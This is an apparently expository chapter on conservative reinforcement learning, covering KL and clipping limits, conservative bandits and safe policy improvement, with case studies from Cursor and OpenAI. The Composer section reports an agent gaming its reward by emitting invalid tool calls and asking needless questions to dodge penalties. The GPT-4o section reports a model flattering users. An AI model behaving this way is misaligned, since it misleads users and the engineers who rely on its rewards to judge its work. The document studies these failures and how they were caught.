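A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and PPO computes a ratio for each token. Many recipes now use *group relative policy optimization*, or GRPO, which samples several responses to the same prompt and computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from its own. GRPO therefore doesn't need a second network to predict rewards. If two of eight answers to a math problem are correct, and correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, the correct answers get an advantage of +0.75 and the others −0.25. Some versions also divide the advantage by the group's standard deviation.

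The standard form of GRPO uses both clipping, which keeps the model near the version that wrote the responses, and a KL penalty, which keeps it near the starting model. Recipes for training reasoning models have often weakened or removed the KL penalty. According to *RL-PLUS* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), two of these recipes, SimpleRL and DAPO, use a very small penalty or none. The rationale is that a model learning to reason at length is supposed to end up far from where it started. Relaxing the penalty makes most sense when a program can check the answers. If the reward comes from a model of human preferences, a large move can take the policy to responses that the preference model scores incorrectly.

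Clipping has lasted better, and *BandPO* (2026) describes it as the dominant approach in language-model training. However, its treatment of rare tokens has drawn criticism. If training raises a token's probability from 0.001% to 0.01%, the ratio is 10, far outside the clipping range, although the probability has changed by only 0.009 percentage points. A fall from 99% to 80% is a change of 19 percentage points, but its ratio of 0.81 is within range. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the ratio a noisy, single-sample estimate of the real change in the policy and replaces it with a limit on the divergence between the two policies. *BandPO* keeps clipping but adjusts the range to the token's probability. *Ratio-Variance Regularized Policy Optimization for Efficient LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) limits the variance of the ratios instead, arguing that hard clipping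 discards the most informative tokens.

Dong and colleagues remove clipping altogether, for a similar reason. Their method, RL-PLUS, also trains on solutions from outside the model and gives extra weight to correct steps to which the model assigned low probability. On six math benchmarks, it scored an average of 5.2 points higher than supervised training followed by GRPO. Since the method changes several things at once, we can't tell from this gain whether removing clipping helped.

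They were concerned that models trained on their own responses often beat the starting model on a single attempt but do worse than it when each gets 128 attempts at a problem. Training raises the probability of solutions the model has already found, and some rarer solutions disappear. Like the greedy clinic, the model gets little evidence about responses it seldom tries.

In large training runs, limits on the ratio have to control errors in the data as well as the size of the step. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, treats stability as one of the main problems of training at this scale. He cites estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training, including reinforcement learning, grew from 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026. Large runs often generate responses and update the model at the same time, so some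 responses come from older versions. The software that generates text can also assign slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the model. If the two probabilities differ by 1% in the same direction on each of 1,000 tokens, the ratio for the whole response is off by a factor of about 21,000.

### Follow the Winners

GRPO needs several attempts from the same starting point, which is hard to arrange for an agent that works on a live service. *Follow the Winners* (de Vries, Lawrence and Dai, 2026) argues that such agents particularly need conservative updates because their tasks are long, successes are rare and hard to verify, and an aggressive update can lock in the effects of luck.

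Their algorithm stores recent attempts, draws small random batches from the store, ranks each batch by reward and trains the policy to imitate the top few. With one winner from each batch of four, the best attempt in a large store enters training at four times the average rate, the median attempt at half the average rate, and the worst never. The size of the winner's lead has no effect. In the KL-penalized update at η = 100, by contrast, a lead of 0.1 multiplies an action's relative weight by about 22,000.

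Keeping one or two winners out of five did about as well as GRPO and PPO on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. On Search-R1, a set of questions that require searching for information, the method answered 35.5% correctly, compared with published figures of 33.6% for GRPO and 32.5% for PPO. De Vries and colleagues treat this result as matching GRPO and PPO, not beating them.

The gentlest filter tried on Sokoban, which keeps the best three of every five attempts, was the one that failed. The success rate peaked at around 40% and then collapsed. When fewer than three attempts in a batch succeed, the filter also keeps failures, which the policy then imitates. This happens in about 68% of batches at a success rate of 40% and in 94% at 20%, so a decline in the success rate leads to further decline. Larger batches and stores reduce the problem but slow down learning.

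Ranking also works less well when results are noisy. In a simple test, the algorithm eventually shifted from the best option toward one with a lower average reward but a much wider spread, because that option's lucky results won too many comparisons. The language-model tests combine ranking with the store of past attempts, so they don't isolate the conservative update's effect. They also used benchmarks rather than the live services that motivate the method.

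### Forgetting

A model that learns a new task can lose older skills, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared reinforcement learning with supervised training, in which the model learns to imitate answers from an outside source. They trained a three-billion-parameter language model on math, science questions and tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. When the two methods performed similarly on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved much more of the old skills, even though its objective included no KL penalty.

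They attribute this to the fact that reinforcement learning uses on-policy data, meaning responses from the model it is updating. Suppose a network must label an even handwritten digit, and any even label counts as correct. It currently answers "2" with 30% probability, "4" with 10% and an odd digit with 60%. Keeping only its correct answers gives a policy that answers "2" 75% of the time and "4" 25% of the time. Its KL divergence from the old policy is 0.92, the smallest possible for a policy that is always correct. Training on outside labels that are always "4" would lead to a divergence of 2.3.

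In an experiment of this kind with small networks, the KL divergence from the starting policy, measured on the new task, predicted forgetting on another task with an R² of 0.96. The change in the network's weights was a much worse predictor, with an R² of at most 0.58. When Shenfeld and colleagues chose labels that minimized the divergence, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. This suggests that forgetting depends on the final policy rather than on the algorithm that produced it.

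The evidence is weaker for language models, where the R² was 0.71. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning forgets less, but the correlation between divergence and forgetting across its models, methods and datasets was only 0.52, or an R² of about 0.27. In some cases a larger divergence came with less forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues didn't test the largest models or online training on data from older policies, which the asynchronous systems in Lambert's lecture rely on. Their results still help explain why a recipe can drop the explicit penalty without the model losing all its older skills, since training on a model's own responses already tends to keep it close to the starting model.

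### When a close policy is still unsafe

Staying close to a trusted policy seems like a good safeguard if the reward is slightly wrong, but language models usually stay close to a learned imitation of human writing instead. The imitation assigns some probability to things people would never do, and *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) shows how a policy can exploit this difference between the imitation and real people.

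Suppose a trusted clinician would never send a threatening text, but a model trained on the clinician's records gives it a 1% probability because the data can't rule it out. The model is still a good imitation, with a KL divergence of only 0.01 between the clinician and the model. A new policy that also sends the threat 1% of the time has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the clinician.

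Their main theorem concerns an idealized imitator that assigns probability to every computable explanation of human behavior, with more for simpler ones. Each explanation has a variant that makes identical predictions until some new event occurs, then predicts reward-maximizing actions. No earlier data can rule the variant out, for the same reason that Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent could never rule out a disastrous copy of the world. The imitator must therefore give the variant some probability, and more if the reward and the event are simple to describe. Once such an event happens, an agent can pursue nearly the highest possible reward with only a small KL divergence from the imitator. More human data helps extremely slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

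The KL divergence from the imitator is small because an agent can incur it once, when it switches behavior. Switching completely to a behavior that the imitator would produce with probability p adds ln(1/p) to the divergence. A limit of 10 *nats*, the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms, therefore allows a behavior that the imitator would produce once in about 22,000 conversations. If the behavior is a simple pattern, the imitator soon assigns a high probability to its continuing, so continuing it adds almost no divergence.

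Cohen and colleagues tested this with Mixtral, an openly available language model. The agent played a teacher and earned more when the student, played by the original model, replied in a positive tone. The system enforced a total budget of 10 or 20 nats for each conversation. With 20, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which earned a neutral score of 0.5 while using little more of the budget. With 10, the agent did this only some of the time. Another language model compared transcripts and rated the original model's teaching better than the 20-nat agent's in 89% of cases and better than the 10-nat agent's in 85%.

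Longer conversations lowered the average divergence per token, but the empty replies were no less frequent. Cohen and colleagues conclude that engineers should watch the total divergence, since the average can be low even when behavior has changed completely.

In the experiment, a poor reward function led to bad teaching, not a catastrophe. Cohen and colleagues also discarded one of the four 10-nat runs because the agent had not learned to earn much reward, so the comparison leaves out a case where the limit may have worked better. The theorem's imitator is impossible to build, and the theorem assumes that policies with nearly the highest reward are simple, which the experiment didn't establish. The experiment did confirm that a policy can redirect an imitator into a simple, unhelpful pattern while staying within a fairly tight limit.

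Other measures of distance can be worse than KL at preventing forbidden actions. A limit on *total variation*, which measures how much probability moves, could allow a 1% chance of an action that the trusted policy never takes. A finite KL limit relative to the trusted policy itself rules that action out. Total variation may still be useful for keeping training steps stable, as in the work on rare tokens.

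Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator, which keeps several plausible models of the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three models give the threatening text probabilities of 5%, 1% and 0%, the imitator uses 0%. As long as the set includes an accurate model of the person, staying close to this imitator is at least as strict as staying close to the person. The probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks for help. Nobody has a practical way to compute such an imitator, and an ensemble would protect against the threat only if at least one member had learned that the person would never send it.

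## Keeping reward near a known baseline while exploring

Limiting how much a policy changes controls lost reward only indirectly. If the clinic replaced its default reminder with another that works equally well, the policy would change completely and attendance would stay the same. Switching to a text that nobody responds to would change the policy just as much, but attendance would fall. A baseline constraint limits the lost reward directly, however much the policy changes.

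Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, introduce the constraint with a fictional company. Its manager wants a bandit algorithm to choose the content of a web page, but the company can't afford to fall more than 10% below its current revenue at any point. If the default earns μ₀ per round on average and the company will accept a loss of a fraction α, the constraint is

total expected reward over the first t rounds ≥ (1 − α) × μ₀ × t, for every t.

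It uses expected rewards, so a run of bad luck doesn't count as a violation.

For the clinic, μ₀ is 0.5 and α is 0.1, so it must average at least 0.45 expected successes per patient at every point. Its *budget* is the amount by which its total expected successes exceed the required total. Each default reminder adds 0.05 to the budget. A reminder the clinic has never sent might work for nobody, so the clinic counts the first try as zero expected successes, which lowers the budget by 0.45. After nine default reminders, the budget is large enough for the clinic to try a new reminder on the tenth patient.

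### Conservative UCB

Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, needs the default's success rate μ₀, the allowed loss α and an acceptable probability of error δ. It repeats these steps for every patient:

1. For each alternative, calculate the average reward so far, plus and minus a margin that shrinks as results come in. If the lower limit is negative, set it to zero. For the default, use μ₀ as both limits.
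2. Take the option with the highest upper limit as the candidate.
3. Add up the current lower limits of all the reminders sent so far, counting each reminder as many times as the clinic has sent it. Add the candidate's lower limit and subtract (1 − α)μ₀t.
4. If the result is zero or more, send the candidate. Otherwise, send the default.
5. Record the outcome and go back to step 1.

The algorithm combines an optimistic choice with a pessimistic check. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the limits hold. The true total is then at least as high as the total in step 3, so the candidate can't break the constraint. The default is always safe because it adds αμ₀ to the budget. Each default reminder therefore also helps make room for the next experiment, so the clinic doesn't get stuck as it can under the lower-confidence rule.

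Step 3 revalues all earlier tries as the evidence improves. Suppose a new reminder has worked for 30 of 50 patients. With the margins from the earlier upper-confidence example, the lower limit on its success rate is about 0.22, so the clinic now counts the 50 tries as 11 successes instead of none. That is still 11.5 short of the required 22.5, and about 230 default reminders cover the difference.

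If results match their averages, the clinic sends the default reminder to about 1,400 of roughly the first 1,850 patients and to none after that. By then, the best alternative's lower limit is close to 0.45. Once it reaches 0.45, sending that alternative adds to the budget instead of drawing on it. Over 10,000 patients, the clinic gets about 225 fewer successes than if it had always sent the best reminder. The shortfall would be about 84 under the same rule without the constraint, and 1,000 if the clinic never left the default.

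The clinic may not know μ₀ exactly. A modified version of the algorithm estimates μ₀ and uses the upper limit of that estimate to calculate how much reward the clinic gave up by exploring. Its regret bound grows at the same rate as the original's.

### The price of the constraint

A simpler plan, which Wu and colleagues call BudgetFirst, sends only the default reminder until the budget covers everything the learning algorithm could lose later. If the algorithm might lose 400 successes, which is about Exp3's bound for the clinic, saving 0.05 successes per patient takes 8,000 patients. Over those patients, the clinic gets 800 fewer successes than it would have with the best reminder.

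The saving period is the worst-case regret divided by αμ₀. BudgetFirst therefore multiplies the regret bound by about 1/(αμ₀), which is 20 in this example. Conservative UCB adds a separate term instead. For K alternatives and T rounds, its regret grows no faster than

√(KTL) + KL/(αμ₀),

where L is a factor that grows logarithmically with T. With four alternatives, a million patients and L at 10, and ignoring constants, the bound without a constraint is about 6,300. Conservative UCB raises it to about 7,100, and BudgetFirst raises it to about 126,000.

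The constants matter a good deal over shorter periods. A more detailed version of the bound depends on how far each option falls short of the best one. If Δ₀ is the default's shortfall and Δᵢ is that of alternative i, the main extra cost of the constraint is at most

6L/(αμ₀) × Σ Δ₀ / max(Δᵢ, Δ₀ − Δᵢ).

For the clinic, the sum is 2.5 and the whole expression is 300L. Even with L at 10, that is 3,000 successes, three times what the clinic would lose over 10,000 patients by never exploring. The guarantee is not very informative at this scale, although the calculation with average results gave an extra loss of only about 140. There is no extra loss if the default is already the best option.

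When α is very small, any algorithm that satisfies the constraint has to risk missing a large improvement. Suppose each alternative is either Δ better or Δ worse than the default, and the results have normally distributed noise with a variance of 1. Telling the two cases apart takes at least about 1/(4Δ²) tries per alternative. If all K alternatives are worse, each try loses Δ, so testing them all loses at least about K/(4Δ). The constraint allows a total loss of only αμ₀T. With α at 0.1%, 10,000 patients and a default that succeeds half the time, that is 5 successes, which is just enough to test four alternatives when Δ is 20 percentage points.

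From this argument, Wu and colleagues derive a worst-case lower bound on regret of about K/(51αμ₀) or √(KT)/7.2, whichever is larger. The bound is 155 successes when α is 0.1%, because of the constraint, and falls to 28 when α is 10%, where it comes from the ordinary difficulty of learning. It is the same even if the clinic has to satisfy the constraint only after the last patient.

Staying near the baseline can increase a learner's regret against the best option, by an amount that depends heavily on the feedback. With full feedback, the learner can keep its shortfall against the baseline nearly constant with almost no increase in that regret.

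The proven bound on the loss added by the constraint is higher with bandit feedback and rewards that follow no stable pattern. Wu and colleagues take an algorithm designed for such rewards and let it choose whenever the reward collected so far would satisfy the constraint even if the next patient didn't attend. Otherwise, they use the default, whose reward they assume is fixed. The extra term in the bound grows with 1/(αμ₀)², which is 400 for the clinic, compared with 20 before, because the algorithm's possible loss grows roughly as a constant times √t, while the allowed loss grows as 0.05t. If the possible loss is 5√t, the allowed loss reaches it only after 10,000 patients. Wu and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm or proof could reduce the extra term.

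The clinic's five success rates come from the paper's simulations, which averaged about 4,000 runs for each result. Over 10,000 rounds, Conservative UCB's regret rose as α approached zero. With α at 0.1, its average regret eventually came close to that of the unconstrained algorithm. Knowing μ₀ in advance made a fairly small difference. Unbalanced MOSS, an earlier algorithm that limits only the final loss, had low regret but broke the constraint in the early rounds. The freedom to explore early was a significant advantage in these simulations, although the lower bound suggests that limiting loss throughout adds as much regret as limiting only the final loss.

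### Reducing unnecessary caution

Much of Conservative UCB's extra loss comes from its estimates rather than from the constraint. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) tested a version that checked the constraint using the true success rates. That version's regret was almost the same as the unconstrained algorithm's. A real system can't make this check, but it can estimate its past reward more accurately.

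Suppose the clinic has sent each of its four alternative reminders to 50 patients, and 90 of the 200 attended. Conservative UCB subtracts a separate margin for each reminder, which leaves a credit of only about 14 successes. But the constraint applies to the total, where errors in the separate averages partly cancel out. Using a single margin for the total raises the credit to about 42 and reduces the number of default reminders needed to offset those 200 tries from about 1,520 to 960.

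The improved algorithm also chooses from more options. If the option with the highest upper limit would risk breaking the constraint, Conservative UCB uses the default. The improved algorithm instead picks the most promising option among those that pass the check, so the clinic can often learn something from a patient who would otherwise have received the default.

Garcelon and colleagues simulated 70 problems with ten options each, a million rounds and α at 5%. They reported results for the problem where their method had the smallest advantage. The single margin reduced regret there by 43%, the wider choice of candidates by 12%, and the two together by more than 51%. The worst-case bound on regret improved only by a constant factor, so the evidence for gains this large comes from the simulations.

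They also relax the constraint so that it applies only at scheduled checkpoints. If the clinic reviews its total after every 500 patients, it can count on the 0.05 that each remaining default reminder would add. It could then try new reminders on the first 50 patients and, even if none of them attended, still meet the target by sending the default to the other 450. Under the original rule, it would have to send nine default reminders before each try. The extra regret falls as the checkpoints get further apart, and it can disappear from the bound. This advantage is lost if a manager may check the total at any moment.

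### When cases differ

A baseline policy often chooses different actions for different people. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) handles this case by assuming that expected reward is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights. Its algorithm, CLUCB, keeps a set of weights consistent with the data. It finds the action with the highest possible reward under any weights in the set, then checks whether total reward would stay close enough to the baseline's under the least favorable weights. If the check fails, it uses the baseline's action for that case.

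The total regret is at most that of the unconstrained method plus a term that doesn't grow with time, because CLUCB returns to the baseline only a finite number of times. This term is larger when α is smaller, but a baseline close to optimal reduces it because each return then adds little regret.

In simulations with 100 actions, Kazerouni and colleagues used the tenth-best action as the baseline. CLUCB never broke the constraint in the first 1,000 rounds, while the unconstrained method often did, especially when α was small. CLUCB learned almost nothing at first, but this initial period got shorter as α rose. After 40,000 rounds, its average regret was approaching that of the unconstrained method.

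Garcelon and colleagues compared CLUCB with their improved version on ratings of 40 jokes, where the system had to learn a new user's taste. With α at 1% and 100,000 rounds, the improved version had less than half of CLUCB's regret. The ratings came from real users, but the researchers simulated the interaction and added artificial noise.

### When returning to the default doesn't help

These algorithms assume that the default works as well after an experiment as it did before. This is false in the earlier example, where a gentle text brings in 60% of patients after another gentle text but only 30% after an urgent one.

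Suppose gentle texts are the default and α is 0.1, so the clinic needs an average of 0.54. An urgent text after a gentle one brings in 70% of patients and appears to add 0.16 to the budget. The clinic then goes back to a gentle text, expecting to add another 0.06, but only 30% of patients attend, which subtracts 0.24. Over the two texts, the budget falls by 0.08 instead of rising by 0.22.

In a separate paper, *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, the same group (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) adapts the constraint to such problems. Comparing actual rewards with the baseline's would be too strict, because even the best policy can have bad luck. Comparing long-run averages would be misleading, because a policy can earn much less than its average while people are still reacting to the previous one. The group instead compares the expected total reward of the sequence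 of policies the system has actually chosen, including these transitions, with the expected total from using the baseline throughout.

The CUCRL2 algorithm keeps a set of models of how people respond. It finds the policy with the highest possible long-run reward under any of these models, then calculates a low estimate of the reward from that policy and all earlier ones, deducting an amount for the transition each time the policy changes. Since the new policy will run for many rounds before the next check, the test also allows for the longest time that policy could run. If the policy fails the test, the system uses the baseline for that period.

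Total regret still grows as √T, as it does without the constraint. However, the number of rounds spent on the baseline can also grow as √T, whereas it stays nearly constant in the simple bandit problem. If the environment resets after a fixed number of steps, as when each new patient starts a course of treatment, the number of courses spent on the baseline grows only logarithmically.

Garcelon and colleagues tested CUCRL2 on a simulated store that decides each month how much stock to order. The baseline earned 0.565 per month, compared with 0.603 for the best policy. In the first 15,000 of 70,000 months, CUCRL2 never broke the constraint at any α tested, while the unconstrained algorithm often did. The experiments re-evaluated old policies as new data arrived, which improves the estimates but invalidates the regret proof.

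The proof also assumes that, under every policy, the system can eventually get from any situation to any other. This excludes cases like the reminder that permanently offends a whole community, where no number of later default reminders could make up for the loss.

### Policies with many parameters

CUCRL2 needs a model of every situation and action, which is impractical for a robot or a neural network. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues, 2023) replaces the model with reweighted records of earlier attempts. Its algorithm, COPTIMIST, picks the policy with the highest upper estimate of its value. It then adds up the lower estimates for this policy and all the earlier ones, and runs the new policy only if the total satisfies the constraint.

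This works only if the permitted policies overlap enough for data from one to help evaluate another. Even then, the margins can be too wide. On a task where a car has to get up a hill, Daoudi and colleagues had to cap the margins because the algorithm needed more than 5,000 attempts to reach the best solution without a cap. The proof doesn't apply to the capped version, although that version never broke the constraint in five runs with α at a generous 50%.

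For neural networks, the method estimates each policy's value with a separate model and measures uncertainty with bootstrapping or an ensemble. On simulated walking and running tasks, it met the baseline constraint most of the time, but it needed a stricter internal target than the real one because value estimates meant to be pessimistic were still too high. The accuracy of the uncertainty estimates therefore limits how reliably the method can meet the constraint.

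### Switching only after a test

A clinic that doesn't want to experiment at all can keep its baseline policy until existing data show that another is better. *High-confidence policy improvement*, developed by Philip Thomas and colleagues, calculates a lower limit on a new policy's value from logged data with good coverage and accepts the policy only if that limit reaches a chosen standard.

*Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping*, or SPIBB, sets a minimum number of logged results for each combination of situation and action. The new policy keeps the baseline's probability for any combination below that minimum and can change the others. The earlier log had 200 results for regular patients and 50 for newcomers. With a minimum of 100, the clinic could send the best reminder to more regulars. It would still send that reminder to only 1% of newcomers, so data on how they respond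 to it would build up slowly.

*Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke, 2020) presents the Safe Exploration Algorithm (SEA), which repeats this kind of test after every record. SEA starts with the baseline in use and trains a new policy on the reweighted log. It calculates a lower limit on the new policy's reward and an upper limit on the reward of the policy in use, and switches to the new policy once the lower limit reaches the upper one. The new policy then produces the data for the next improvement.

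A policy can take a long time to pass the test. With the clinic's earlier log, in which only 2.5% of 10,000 patients got the best alternative, SEA's formula gives a lower limit of about 0.43 for always sending that reminder and an upper limit of about 0.54 for the policy in use. If results match their averages, the switch happens after about 31,000 patients, by which time the clinic has lost about 3,250 successes. A strict test can also favor larger changes, because a smaller advantage is harder to prove. A policy that sends the alternative to only half the patients would take about 42,000 patients to pass.

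Jagerman and colleagues tested SEA on text classification and on ranking search results, using datasets with known answers and simulated feedback. With perfect feedback on one set of newsgroup posts, SEA collected about 540,000 more correct answers than the baseline over a million rounds. An online method that explored at random in a small share of rounds gained about 500,000.

The ranking tests with very noisy clicks show both the benefit and the cost of waiting for proof. Performance here is a ranking score between 0 and 1, added up over 10 million searches:

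| Dataset | Online method, compared with baseline | SEA, compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|
| MSLR-WEB10K | +849,714 | +0.8 |
| Yahoo Webscope | +403,140 | +1.2 |
| Istella-s | −138,289 | 0 |

SEA never switched in these three tests. It avoided a loss on one dataset but missed much larger gains on the other two.

Jagerman and colleagues prove that, at any one time, SEA has at least a 90% chance of not deploying a policy worse than the one in use. This doesn't guarantee a 90% chance of avoiding every bad switch over millions of checks, for the same reason that repeated ordinary confidence intervals eventually fail. SEA also trains and tests each policy on the same records, and the proof doesn't account for the resulting optimizer's curse. SEA made no bad switches in the experiments, but neither did a version that compared the estimates without margins, and that version often learned faster.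 The experiments therefore don't show that the margins were necessary.

A system can also test whether its *current* policy has become implausible. *Rarely-switching linear bandits* (Lansdell, Triantafillou and Kording, 2019) applies this test to rules such as treatment thresholds, which doctors can't keep changing. Its algorithms keep the current threshold while it is consistent with the data. Once it isn't, one version moves the threshold just far enough to become plausible again, and another moves it to the best estimate.

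In simulations with four actions and 10,000 rounds, the second version needed only about five policy changes and had nearly the lowest regret. The first made more changes, but fewer of them made the policy worse. CLUCB never fell below its baseline but learned most slowly and had the highest regret, even though its baseline was the best single action. Ordinary linear upper-confidence choice fell below the baseline in about 6% of rounds. The rarely switching methods seldom fell below it, but they don't guarantee this. Like greedy systems, they rely on variation among cases for exploration.

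### What an average leaves unprotected

A baseline constraint protects total expected reward but not each patient's outcome. With α at 0.1, the clinic could send 10% of its patients a text that none of them can read. If the default still worked for half of the others, average attendance would be exactly 0.45, which satisfies the constraint. If those patients made up an entire language group, nobody in that group would attend.

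The clinic could apply the constraint to each group separately, but each group would then need its own budget. A group of only 200 patients would allow about 20 first tries. Smaller groups would get more protection but benefit less from learning.

Because the constraint adds up reward from the beginning, a good past record can also hide later harm. Suppose the clinic has used the best reminder for 10,000 patients and 6,000 attended. Its budget is 1,500, enough to cover 3,333 consecutive patients who don't attend. Conservative UCB wouldn't choose a text with an estimated attendance rate that low. But if the best reminder suddenly stopped working, averages based on years of success would be slow to reflect the change, and the constraint could remain satisfied throughout. A limit on losses over the latest 500 patients would catch the problem sooner but leave less room to explore.

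The reward may also omit the harm altogether. An alarming text could raise attendance while causing distress, and each one sent would increase the clinic's budget. Daoudi and colleagues distinguish the baseline constraint from methods that limit a separate quantity, such as the number of patients who report distress. A separate limit can rule out even the policy with the highest reward, but the clinic has to decide in advance which harms to measure. Jagerman and colleagues point out that designing such a measure may be impossible for some systems.

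## Systems updated from live user feedback

Several companies train software on its users' reactions, and some have published accounts of how they do it. The engineers rely on tests, monitoring and the ability to restore an older version. None of these accounts describes a formal guaranteed minimum for total reward.

### Cursor Tab

Cursor is a code editor, and Tab is its model for predicting what a programmer will do next. The model runs whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, handling over 400 million requests a day. If the model's confidence is high enough, the editor shows a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) explains how Cursor trains the model on whether programmers accept its suggestions.

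Wrong suggestions distract people, so the model has to learn when to show nothing. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a suggestion has a probability p of being accepted, showing it earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance earns -0.15. A suggestion is worth showing only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on whether the model jumps to other places in the code.

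Cursor updates the model with a *policy gradient* method, in which the policy acts partly at random and the updates make well-rewarded actions more likely and badly rewarded ones less likely. Suppose the model shows a certain kind of suggestion with probability q, and one adjustable number controls the log-odds of showing it. The average update to that number is proportional to q(1 − q)(p − 0.25). If p is 40%, this product is 0.0375 when q is 50% but only about 0.0015 when q is 1%. The update is therefore about 25 times smaller when the model has almost stopped showing a useful suggestion than when it shows it half the time.

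This method needs on-policy data, meaning data produced by the current model, so each update makes the existing records slightly out of date. Cursor therefore releases a new *checkpoint*, or saved version of the model, and collects fresh responses. One round takes 1.5 to 2 hours, which allows 12 to 16 rounds a day. If traffic were spread evenly over the day and all of it went to the newest checkpoint, each round would cover 25 to 33 million requests. Jackson and colleagues describe no separate test before each release.

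The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher accept rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. For example, if the old accept rate was 25%, 1,000 suggestions would have produced 250 acceptances and 750 rejections. The new model would make 790 suggestions, with about 253 acceptances and 537 rejections. A model can raise its accept rate by showing only the suggestions most likely to be accepted, but that would normally reduce the number accepted. The result is therefore encouraging, although it doesn't show whether programmers kept the code they accepted. Jackson and colleagues also don't describe a randomized comparison, so other differences between the two models may have contributed.

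### Cursor Composer

Composer is Cursor's programming agent, which reads files, edits code and runs commands to carry out a user's request. Its main training takes place in simulated coding sessions, described in the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Simulating the computer is much easier than simulating the person who gives the instructions, so Cursor also trains on real sessions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described this loop in March 2026:

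1. The current checkpoint works on real requests, and the editor records how users respond.
2. Cursor collects billions of tokens from these sessions and converts the responses into rewards.
3. The training system adjusts all the model's weights.
4. Engineers run the new checkpoint on test suites, including CursorBench, a set of tasks from their own coding sessions.
5. If the tests show no significant decline, Cursor releases the checkpoint.

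The whole process takes about five hours, so the data stay almost fully on-policy. But the rewards are noisy, and each update needs a large batch to make progress.

In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. The post gives no sample sizes or margins of error. The tests cover the whole loop, so they don't show how much the short interval between releases contributed.

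### How Composer gamed its reward

Composer learned two ways to avoid bad rewards without doing better work, a problem called *reward hacking*. The first involved tool calls, the commands an agent uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so the model learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

Suppose a valid attempt at a hard task succeeds 20% of the time, with a reward of 1 for success and −1 for failure. Valid attempts then earn −0.6 on average, and each recorded failure makes them less likely. Broken calls never enter the data, so they go unpenalized and become more common as valid attempts become less likely, since the probabilities must sum to 1. Cursor fixed this by recording broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call also earns −1, a valid attempt is better by 0.4 on average.

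Here the policy could create gaps in the data. Microsoft's Decision Service avoids such gaps by using default rewards. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how they found the broken calls.

The second, subtler problem was that part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking the user a clarifying question. Questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward function did not penalize asking too many. If the reward function had stayed the same, the model would have edited less and less. Through monitoring, engineers noticed that the share of responses with edits was falling, and they changed the reward function until that share stabilized.

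Tab's reward also gives 0 for doing nothing, which makes sense when nobody has asked for a suggestion. Composer's users have asked for work, so an unnecessary question wastes their time even if it never produces bad code, and the reward for inaction has to reflect the lost time.

The main training needed similar supervision. The Composer 2 report describes one model that started leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments and another that came to use only the terminal. Engineers watched for such behavior and sometimes added rewards to correct it. They also built tests for ambiguous requests and for questions that call for an answer but no edits. A model that never edited anything could do well on the question tests, so engineers would still need to monitor how often the model makes edits.

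Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking a bigger risk but also harder to get away with, because real users notice bad work. The second point holds only if users' complaints affect the reward or reach the engineers, and the system in the first case discarded this evidence.

### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI changed ChatGPT much less often, making five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after introducing it in May 2024. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why it withdrew one of them within days. *Sycophancy* is a tendency to flatter or agree with users even when this doesn't help them.

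The update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before the release, OpenAI ran offline tests, safety evaluations and an A/B test with a small number of users, and had expert staff try the model.

The offline tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, mostly in tone and style. The hands-on testing did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it. The company had to choose between the favorable measurements and the testers' impressions, and it released the update.

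The release began on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fueling anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late that night. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

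*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The later account adds that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings probably amplified the problem because they can favor agreeable answers, and memory made it worse in some cases.

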